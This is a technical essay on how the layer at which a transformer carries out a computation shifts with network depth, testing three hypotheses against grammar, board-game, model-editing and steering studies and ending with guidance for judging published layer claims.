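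Each sentence comes from a tree. A symbol at the top turns into two symbols, each of those turns into two more, and so on down to the tokens. The tree has height H (L is the number of blocks). In the main experiments H = 4, which gives sentences of 16 tokens. Each symbol can turn into any of four pairs, and no two symbols at the same level share a pair, so a complete pair always identifies its parent. The two languages share the rules of the upper levels but have different rules and symbols in the lower ones. Translating a sentence means keeping the upper part of its tree and regenerating the lower part with the other language's rules.

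The best possible way to predict the next token is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities along the branches of a tree. For example, suppose a network has read the first three of the four tokens in a tree with H = 2.

1. Tokens one and two identify their parent.
2. That parent limits which symbol can stand next to it.
3. That neighbouring symbol, together with token three, limits what token four can be.

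The first step, called encoding, goes up the tree, and the other two, called decoding, go down. In general there are H − 1 encoding steps and H decoding steps, or 2H − 1 in total. For H = 4 that makes seven steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

If the network follows the algorithm, its states for a sentence and its translation should be most similar about halfway through, when it has finished going up the tree and has only started to come down, because the symbols near the top are the same in both languages. Doshi and colleagues measured this by finding a sentence's nearest neighbour among the states for one language, then checking how close the translations of those two sentences were in the other. In transformers with eight blocks, averaged over four seeds, similarity was low at both ends and highest in the middle. Linear maps from the transformers' states to the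 algorithm's successive results also matched up in roughly the expected order.

### What happened when they added layers

Doshi and colleagues then trained transformers of different depths on the same data. In networks with at least 2H − 1 blocks, the similarity curve kept its shape and stretched to cover any additional layers.

Suppose the peak is at k = 4 in an 8-block network. In a 16-block network, it would be at k = 4 if training completed each step as early as possible, at k = 12 if training kept the peak the same distance from the output, and at k = 8 if training stretched the whole computation, as the relative-depth hypothesis predicts. This comparison gives stronger evidence than a match between published models because both networks have the same data and task.

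The comparison is qualitative, however, with no fitted slope. Similarity has to be low at both ends, because the first and last layers handle the tokens of one particular language. A peak one or two blocks away from exact proportionality would therefore be hard to notice. Probes for the symbols at each level of the tree would test this more sharply. Doshi and colleagues trained such probes to test whether the two languages share coordinates. The same probes could show how the layer where each level becomes readable changes with L.

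Below the minimum depth, a network's predictions get worse because it can't fit in all the steps. If each block can complete one step, a seven-block network has only one possible place for each of the seven steps. The three hypotheses make different predictions only when there are spare blocks, and an eight-block network has just one.

### A shortcut that would look like output distance

The grammar also has a faster solution, which takes H + 1 steps, or five for H = 4. Because every tree has the same shape, a network can combine all the results of encoding in one final update instead of going down the tree level by level. Encoding then continues almost to the end, so the similarity between translations peaks at the second-to-last layer.

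The solution a network learns depends on its training data. Doshi and colleagues varied the number of training sentences and how often a part of a sentence appeared in the other language. The networks consistently followed the full algorithm when 10% of parts were switched, but their similarity curves fitted the shortcut better when none were. A likely reason is that in a mixed sentence the network has to determine which language's rules apply to the next part, which favours going down the tree step by step.

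If the final update always takes one block, the peak would be at k = 7 in an 8-block network and k = 15 in a 16-block one, a slope of 1. With the full algorithm, the peak would be at k = 4 and k = 8, a slope of 0.5. Two researchers using the same architecture and grammar could then reach opposite conclusions because only one included mixed sentences. But the account of stretching concerns the full algorithm, so a deeper network might also spread the final update over several blocks.

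A sweep could also mix the two solutions. A six-block network is too shallow for the full algorithm's seven steps but deep enough for the shortcut's five. If it learned the shortcut, it would peak at k = 5, while a 16-block network running the full algorithm would peak at k = 8. The slope between those peaks would be 0.3, which describes neither solution.

Doshi and colleagues expect networks trained on natural language to tend to learn the full algorithm, because sentences vary in structure. To check this, they trained networks on a grammar in which a symbol can turn into either two or three others. The network then has to work out the shape of the tree as it reads, which rules out the shortcut. Similarity again peaked at intermediate layers. A language model might still use something like the shortcut where the structure is predictable, as in a fixed phrase.

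Networks can also differ in how much of the grammar they learn. A network trained on too few sentences learns only the rules near the tokens, so its computation has fewer steps. The test loss falls in stages as the training set grows, and each plateau matches the loss calculated for a predictor that knows the rules up to a certain level. A researcher can therefore use the loss to check that a shallow and a deep network have learned the same number of levels, although equal loss on ordinary text would not establish this.

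### Two board games that seem to disagree

Small networks trained on board games give two more comparisons, with apparently opposite results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-block and a 16-block network, both with a width of 512, on the same 16 million chess games. The networks received only the written moves, but linear probes could recover which piece stood on each square. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the shallower network, and the deeper one didn't reach a comparable level until layer 12.

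If a computation sits at layer 6 of 8, a fixed index predicts layer 6 in the deeper network, relative depth predicts layer 12 and output distance predicts layer 14. If the layer numbers start at zero, the observed layers, 6 and 12, become k = 7 and k = 13, and relative depth still fits best but misses by one block. There was only one network of each depth, and the deeper one played better, winning 64% of its games against a weak setting of the Stockfish chess program, compared with 46% for the shallower one. Probes for the players' skill were most accurate at the last layer, which fits relative depth and output distance equally well.

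Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight blocks on random games of Othello. In the 8-block network, a probe for the state of the board was 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 94.8% after the second, and levelled off at 99.5% from the sixth. Accuracy at the first layer was similar in the networks with one, four and eight blocks, which fits the fixed-index hypothesis. If the computation kept its relative depth, accuracy at the first layer of the 4-block network should instead match accuracy at the second layer of the 8-block one.

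The difference might arise because the computation needs a minimum number of blocks. The 8-block Othello network's representation of the board kept improving for six blocks, so a 4-block network may need every block to do as much as it can. In chess, the 8-block network was finished by layer 6, so the 16-block network has plenty of extra blocks over which to spread the work. This explanation came after the results, and the games differ in other ways. If it is right, accuracy at the first layer should fall below 90.8% in Othello networks with 16 or 32 blocks.

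Hazineh and colleagues also overwrote the board state inside the networks to see whether the next move changed. It changed in the 4-block and 8-block networks but not in the 1-block network, even though a probe could read the board there. They conclude that the 1-block network doesn't use this information. But if the overwrite comes after the only block, no later block can use it, so the test would probably fail whatever the network had learned.

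### What small tasks leave open

The grammar experiments show that training can spread a computation over more layers when a network has layers to spare. They also suggest that a modest change in the data could keep the same computation at a fixed distance from the output. Either would be a counterexample to the claim that one hypothesis holds for every computation, but neither shows how common each case is in large models.

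One reason is that the networks in the grammar experiments had to fit seven steps into about as many blocks, while a language model may have 80 blocks and run many computations of different lengths in them. A seven-step computation could spread over all 80 blocks or take up ten, with other computations before and after it. The small networks also trained on the same sentences up to 128 times, far more often than a language model usually trains on a text. Doshi and colleagues found a similar curve for the similarity between English and Polish in OLMo-3-7B, which makes the grammar a more plausible model of translation. But results from one language model can't show how the curve changes with the number of blocks.

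### What happens to a function when someone edits the network

It is much cheaper to change the depth of an existing network. The drawback is that, without further training, a function moves with the weights that perform it. The edit therefore decides where the function ends up:

| Edit | New position of an unchanged function | Hypothesis it matches automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Remove blocks above it | Same k | Fixed index |
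| Insert blocks above it | Same k | Fixed index |
| Insert blocks below it | Same L − k | Output distance |
| Run every block twice in a row | About the same k/L | Relative depth |

Inserting eight blocks in the middle of GPT-2 Medium leaves the sublayer that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" the same number of blocks from the output. The edit itself fixes that distance, so it isn't evidence of where training would have put this step in a 32-block network. The experiment can only show whether the sublayer still performs the step in its new position.

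Failure is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lim showed that a block's output depends on the outputs of earlier blocks, so inserting or removing blocks changes the input to every later block. A function may fail because its input changed, even if its new position would otherwise suit it. Their two criteria for choosing blocks to remove, one based on similarity and one on joint effects, often agreed in Pythia but diverged in Amber, so the result of a removal experiment may depend on how the researcher selects the blocks.

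### Cutting off the top

Removing the upper blocks deletes their computation and also leaves the output head with states in a format it wasn't trained to use. Training a new head for each cut removes most of this mismatch.

*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate readout at each layer of TabPFN-3, a 24-block transformer that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. Average accuracy over 72 tasks was 82.2% after three blocks and 85.6% after all 24. Most of the information needed for the answer is therefore available after three blocks, and the other 21 add 3.4 percentage points.

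The average combines examples that gained different amounts from the later layers. About 72% of predictions settled on their final class early and stayed there, while rows that were hard to tell apart from those of another class gained more. The same network's later layers would look more important on a benchmark with more of these difficult rows.

Cutting TabPFN-3 after the third of its 24 blocks and training a new head there amounts to probing for the final answer. It shows how much of the answer the new head can read from the third block's output, but a 3-block network trained from the start could do better or worse. The smaller network's blocks would have to produce the answer themselves, while the first three blocks of TabPFN-3 also have to prepare information for the 21 that follow.

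Gong and colleagues also replaced different blocks with repeated runs of a single block, and changed the order of blocks. Both changes reduced accuracy on average, so the trained network's blocks are not freely interchangeable. A network trained from the start to reuse one block might work much better.

### Copying the middle and continuing to train

Functions can move to different layers if training continues after an edit. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues started with a few layers, repeatedly copied four from the middle, inserted the copies there and kept training. The resulting 24-block models, with 1.7 billion parameters, had almost the same loss as an ordinary model of the same size (1.96 or 1.97).

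Even so, the models used their layers differently. On a task that involves assigning values to variables, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 according to a tuned lens, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. The models had nearly the same depth and loss, so their training history must have moved the point where the answer became readable. None of the three hypotheses covers such a shift, as was also true of the models that Curth and colleagues fine-tuned.

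The grown models also repeated a pattern every four layers, with the attention sublayer contributing least at the start of each group and most at the end. Swapping whole groups of four did much less damage than in the ordinary model, but reversing the order of four consecutive layers did a lot of damage. A function that recurs in every group has no single k to plot against L, and adding another group would add another copy of the function.

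Growing a network from the middle also favours one pattern by construction. New layers always go into the middle, so the first layers keep their distance from the input and the last layers keep their distance from the output. When such a model grows from 12 blocks to 24, it would therefore start with fixed ends and a stretched middle, whatever pattern training would have produced in two separate networks. Comparing the two stages would reveal something about ordinary training only if it showed that functions had moved away from the positions they inherited.

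### Growing upwards from frozen layers

In *Growing Transformers*, Bochkov (2025) grew networks from the bottom up. In the main comparison, he trained three blocks, froze them, added three more on top, and trained only the new blocks and the output head. He then added a final three blocks in the same way, for a total of nine.

This procedure guarantees a slope of 0 for anything the early blocks do. The first three blocks have fixed weights and receive nothing from the blocks above, so they produce exactly the same states in the 3-block, 6-block and 9-block versions, and any probe on them would give the same curve. A researcher who mistook the three versions for an ordinary model family would find perfect support for the fixed-index hypothesis.

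Under this restriction, the grown network performed worse, ending with a perplexity of 4.12, compared with 3.71 for a 9-block network that used the same frozen embedding but trained all its blocks together. Joint training may give the lower blocks a different role, but Bochkov ran each setup only once and didn't measure where in the network any function is carried out. In a longer run with 16 blocks, he added stages that trained small corrections to every layer. Because the lower layers could change during those stages, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

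### Different residual connections

All three hypotheses also assume that adding a block has the same effect in every network. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of connecting and normalising layers in models with about 400 million parameters, making each model narrower as they made it deeper. They tried several learning rates for each design and used the best one. The table gives the prediction loss for three designs, where lower is better.

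| Design | How a layer gets its input | Loss, 16 blocks | Loss, 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | From one running sum of all earlier outputs | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections (HC) | From several parallel streams with learned mixing | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full attention residuals (Full AttnRes) | From a weighted mix of all earlier outputs | 2.751 | 2.718 |

Making the networks deeper and narrower made the standard design slightly worse but improved HC and Full AttnRes, which continued to improve up to 70 blocks.

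How much the later layers depended on each other also varied with the design. Wang and colleagues applied the block-skipping measure of Csordás and colleagues to the last three quarters of the 32-block models. In about 1% of block pairs with pre-normalisation, 7% with HC and 16% with Full AttnRes, skipping the earlier block changed the later block's update by more than 45%. Swapping the two blocks changed the loss by more than 15% in about 8%, 35% and 46% of pairs, respectively. Late layers may therefore be nearly interchangeable only in the standard pre-normalisation design.

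These designs also affect the measurements. The logit lens relies on each block only adding to one stream, which isn't true of HC or Full AttnRes. Wang and colleagues therefore had to choose substitutes for that stream: the sum of the streams for HC, and the mix that the next layer reads for Full AttnRes. The lens's prediction moved steadily towards the final one with pre-normalisation, but it moved back and forth with Full AttnRes, so the first and last crossings of a threshold could be far apart. The same threshold could then give different emergence layers in two 32-block models for reasons unrelated to depth.

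Block AttnRes has a dependence on depth built in, because it saves the combined output of a group of layers at eight points in the network, however deep the network is. The groups therefore get longer as L grows. Until the network saves its first group, its layers mostly read the embedding again and make almost no use of each other's results. This stretch lasted 2, 5 and 8 layers in models with 16, 24 and 32 blocks. Those values lie exactly on the line k = 0.375L − 4. The intermediate slope probably comes from the save schedule.

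Wang and colleagues note that recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have adopted related designs. Most of the evidence about where computations sit comes from GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, which use a single residual stream, so it may not apply to these newer models.

Researchers could use the released DepthBench checkpoints to test location directly. For the three designs in the table, the models have 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 42 and 70 blocks. With a scatter of two blocks, the 95% interval on the slope would be about ±0.11, or ±0.27 without the 70-block model. Width falls from 1,216 to 640 as depth increases, whereas in Pythia the deeper models are mostly wider. If wider blocks accomplish more, width would lower the slope in Pythia and raise it in DepthBench. If pre-normalised models in both families had the same slope, width would be an unlikely explanation for it.

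## Choosing a layer in a new model and judging a published claim

Most people who want to reuse a layer choice can't train a family of networks first. They have a layer that works in one model, a second model with a different number of blocks, and a limited budget. The three hypotheses can still narrow their search for a layer in the second model.

### Carrying a layer choice to another model

A reasonable procedure is:

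1. Convert the known layer to k, and look up L for both models.
2. Start at the same relative depth in the new model.
3. Work out the layers that a fixed index and a fixed distance from the output would predict.
4. Measure every layer between the lowest and highest of the three predictions, plus a few blocks on either side.
5. Choose the best layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

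A researcher can start with relative depth without believing it is the right rule, because the layer it predicts always falls between those predicted by absolute layer and distance from the output. This limits the error if either of the other rules turns out to be right. Their predictions differ by exactly the difference in depth between the two models, so the search is short when the models have similar depths.

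Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, report layer numbers that can be used to test the procedure. They asked models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and looked for the attention heads responsible for the answer. They ran a prompt whose answer was "No", replaced one head's output with that head's output when the two numbers were swapped, and measured how far the model moved towards "Yes".

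In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 blocks, the most important head was in layer 17. Layers are numbered from zero, so k = 18 after that layer. For the 36-block Qwen3-4B, a fixed index predicts k = 18, relative depth predicts 23.1 and output distance predicts 26. The most important head in that model was in layer 22, or k = 23.

The Qwen2.5 models give a similar result. The head was at k = 19 in the 28-block 7B model. For the 36-block 3B model, that predicts k = 19 by absolute layer, 24.4 by relative depth and 27 by distance from the output. The head was at k = 25. The deeper model in this pair has fewer parameters, so a tendency for computations to occur later in larger models can't explain both shifts.

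The relative-depth guess was therefore within one block both times. Fitting all four Qwen models gives typical errors of 0.8 blocks for relative depth, 1.5 for output distance and 2.9 for a fixed index. But four models at two depths are very little evidence. The slope is 0.69, and its 95% interval (about ±0.60) includes 1.

The procedure would have worked less well between families. In the 32-block Llama 3 8B, the strongest head was at k = 16, while the predictions from the 28-block Qwen models range from 18 to 23. The strongest heads in the two families may also do different things. In the Qwen models, the states entering the key layer didn't yet separate true comparisons from false ones. In Llama they already did at k = 13, so the strongest head was probably passing on a signal that earlier layers had produced. Searching every layer is safer when the new model comes from another family.

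Step 5 matters because the best of many layers will look good by luck. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 50 prompts. If the errors are independent, the best layer will score about 65% on average. Luck usually raises the best score by less than this because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, but the researcher can only find out how much by testing on new prompts.

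### What a failure at one layer means

Testing too few layers can produce a false null, where an experiment finds nothing because the effect exists at a layer nobody tested. An attempt to repeat Lindsey's injected-concept experiment shows how this could happen. The original experiment worked best about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1. A researcher tried the same test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has 126 blocks, and injected vectors for two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84.

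The model succeeded in none of 400 trials and raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The researcher described layer 84 as about 64% of the depth, but 84 divided by 126 is 67%. The layer was therefore a good match for "two thirds", but anyone who applied the 64% to a third model would start a few blocks too early.

The choice of layer 84 assumes that the best injection layer keeps its relative depth. The depth of Claude Opus 4.1 isn't public, so the alternatives have to come from another model. Macar and colleagues' best layer in Gemma 3 27B, k = 38 of 62, gives these predictions for a 126-block model:

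| Hypothesis | Predicted k, of 126 |
|---|---|
| Fixed index | 38 |
| Relative depth | 77 |
| Output distance | 102 |

If injections worked only near k = 38, an experiment at layer 84 would be more than 40 blocks too late. It would produce no successes even in a model that could do the task perfectly, and more trials at the same layer wouldn't help.

The researcher also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, again without success. Those layers cover most of the range between the relative-depth and output-distance predictions, but the researcher tested none between k = 38 and k = 70. A computation would fall in that gap if its location moves by less than about half a block for each block added to the network.

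The total number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each combination of concept, strength and prompt wording had only 20. A combination with a true success rate of 10% would produce no successes in 20 trials about 12% of the time. Two concepts are also a small sample, since a model may detect some concepts and not others.

The null result is evidence against the claim that any large model trained as an assistant will report concepts injected two thirds of the way through its layers. It doesn't show that Llama lacks the ability, because other layers, concepts or injection strengths might work. The researcher also used a version of the model with weights stored at lower precision, which may have affected the result.

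One check did show that the vector was reaching the output, because at high strengths the model named the concept, although the rest of its text was nonsense. A better check would be to run the same code on Gemma 3 27B at the layer where Macar and colleagues succeeded. If that worked, a software error would be unlikely to explain the Llama result.

The researcher tentatively suggests that Anthropic's training produces the ability and Meta's doesn't. The training may well matter, but Gemma's results suggest that other methods can produce the ability too.

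### Layer patterns that didn't carry over

Sometimes no choice of layer rescues a method in a new model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that other researchers had developed on a handful of models:

- DoLa tries to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It reads the earlier layer with the logit lens.
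- Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with solved examples. Adding the total at one layer should make the model do the task without examples.
- Task vectors replace the whole state at one layer with the state from a prompt that contains examples.

DoLa worked on the models its developers had used, the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, only Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B improved clearly. In the models whose layers they plotted, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing the output with an earlier layer did little to show which answer was right.

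The search for DoLa's earlier layer also shows that depth can't explain every difference between models. Da Silva and colleagues tried each quarter of the network in turn. Among their three models with 80 blocks, the last quarter was best in Llama 2 70B, the first in Llama 3 70B and the third in Qwen 2 72B. The best and worst quarters differed by 11 percentage points in Qwen but only about one point in each Llama model, so the order in the Llama models may be noise.

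For the other two methods, the study tried every layer in up to 36 models from 14 families. The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. With task vectors, the best layer often worked well but the average layer did poorly, so choosing the wrong layer would often give poor results.

A full search often wasn't enough. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which each method, at its best layer, reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five solved examples.

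| Method | Reached half | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after tuning strength and number of heads | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues present these figures as optimistic because the figures reflect the best result over all the settings. They compared the models' depths, attention types and other design features but found no pattern that explained the failures. So a researcher who applies a method to a new model should allow for the possibility that no layer works, and decide before searching what score would count as success.

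### Finding the useful range again in each model

Choosing a range of layers raises the same problem twice, because the start and the end may shift differently between models. In *ReLoop-UME*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) worked with models that turn text, images and video into vectors, so that a search query ends up close to the items that match it. They wanted to improve these vectors by running some of the blocks several times, and had to decide which ones.

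At each layer, they calculated how much more similar a query was to its correct match than to most of the wrong ones, then fitted three straight segments to the curve. This difference stayed low in the early layers, rose through a middle range, and changed abruptly at the end, where the model converts its result into the final vector. The layer numbers start at zero.

| Models | Blocks | Early layers | Middle range | Final mapping | Relative depth where the middle starts | Blocks left at that point |
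|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 0–16 | 17–26 | 27 | 0.61 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 0–11 | 12–22 | 23 | 0.50 | 12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed fraction of the depth correctly places the start of the middle range in both groups. The range starts after 17 blocks in the 28-block models and after 12 in the 24-block model, where the same fraction of the depth would be 14.6 blocks.

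The paper didn't test whether the range starts at a fixed distance from the output. That hypothesis would predict a start at block 13, which is only one block off, and separate training runs of the 28-block models also differed by a block. This isn't enough to conclude that output distance is correct, because the comparison covers only two depths and 18 of the 24 blocks in Qwen3.5-2B use a different kind of attention. The start also moves by 1.25 blocks for each added block, which is more than any of the three hypotheses allows.

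The final mapping takes up only the last block in all four models. This is consistent with a fixed distance from the output, but relative depth predicts almost the same boundary, 23.1 instead of 23. The fitting rule also required at least one block in the final segment, so the segment couldn't have been any shorter.

The choice of which layers to repeat affected the score. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average over 78 tasks was 60.6 when every block ran once and 63.2 when layers 17–26 ran four times. Including layer 27 in the repeated range lowered the score to 62.3, removing about a third of the gain. Repeating the early layers instead gave 60.2, slightly worse than repeating nothing.

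Wang and colleagues advise locating the range again whenever the underlying model, training data, training objective or readout changes. They didn't try the fraction-based range in Qwen3.5-2B, so it isn't known how much worse the results would have been with it.

### A checklist for published claims

Someone reading a claim about where a computation sits can ask seven questions:

1. **What did the researchers locate?** A probe, a patch and a lens can each give a different layer.
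2. **How did they count layers?** The starting number matters most for claims about the first or last few blocks.
3. **How many different depths did they test?** Several models with the same number of blocks count as one depth.
4. **What else changed with depth?** Width is the usual problem, followed by training data and model family.
5. **Does the result survive another threshold?** The same applies to a different landmark, such as the onset instead of the peak.
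6. **Did they compare all three hypotheses?** A good fit for relative depth means little if output distance fits equally well.
7. **How large is the uncertainty?** It should be small compared with the gap between the predictions.

### Applying the checklist to a claim about stored facts

Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues claim in *Evolution of LLM Stages*, a project from David Bau's interpretability lab, that models of all sizes store facts "almost at the same relative layer depths". They used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues.

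The word "store" goes beyond the method, which finds only states that the output depends on. The project's own probes also gave a different result, decoding the answer from the early layers of larger models but only after about the halfway point in smaller ones. The claim can therefore only be about causal tracing, not about facts in general.

Gandikota and colleagues also report that the model uses the answer 7 to 9 layers after a probe can first read it. If both events happened at the same relative depth in every model, the gap would be twice as long in a 32-block model as in a 16-block one. A gap of 7 to 9 layers in every model would therefore mean that at least one of the events does not stay at the same relative depth.

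For the second question, the claim holds up well, because an off-by-one error barely changes a percentage.

The range of depths is harder to judge. Another part of the project compares Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Meta's recent models of those sizes have 16, 28 and 32 blocks. Suppose the causal tracing used the same three models, and the strongest effect in the smallest was at k = 5. In the 32-block model, the predictions would be 5 for a fixed index, 10 for relative depth and 21 for output distance. A result near 5 or 10 would rule out output distance, but causal tracing often restores about five neighbouring layers at once, which is as wide as the gap between those two predictions.

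The largest of these models is also twice as wide as the smallest. Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning the 8B model and training them on the outputs of larger models, so some of their layers' positions may come from the 8B model.

The claim is weakest on the last three questions. The written account gives no figure for "almost", no alternative thresholds, no comparison with the other two hypotheses and no estimate of error.

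Another finding from the same project is easier to test. Gandikota and colleagues found that blocking attention from the subject of a sentence to its last token lowered accuracy when they did it between about 40% and 70% of the depth in all the models. In a 16-block model, that is roughly k = 6 to 11. In a 32-block model, the range would be 6 to 11 if the index stayed the same, 13 to 22 if relative depth did, and 22 to 27 if distance from the output did. These ranges hardly overlap, so if the 40% and 70% figures hold in both models, they are good evidence for relative depth.

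For stored facts, a more defensible claim would be, "In the models we tested, causal tracing had its strongest effects at similar relative depths, but we have not ruled out that these effects occur at a fixed layer index."

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The sentences in this table show how much one can claim at each level of evidence. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | What one can write |
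|---|---|
| One model | "Patching has its largest effect at layer 20 of this model (k = 20 of 32)." |
| Several models with the same depth | "The largest effect is at k = 19 to 21 in three 32-block models. This doesn't show what happens at other depths." |
| Two depths | "The largest effect is at k = 20 of 32 and k = 29 of 48. This is closer to the relative-depth prediction (30) than to a fixed index (20) or a fixed distance from the output (36)." |
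| Several depths in one family, with width also changing | "From 12 to 48 blocks, the location moves by 0.62 blocks per added block (95% interval 0.52 to 0.72). This fits a constant relative depth, but width may contribute." |
| Several depths at the same width, with several seeds and thresholds | "From 12 to 48 blocks, the computation stays at a fixed distance from the output, about four blocks (slope 0.99, 95% interval 0.95 to 1.03). The other two hypotheses fit worse at every threshold we tried." |
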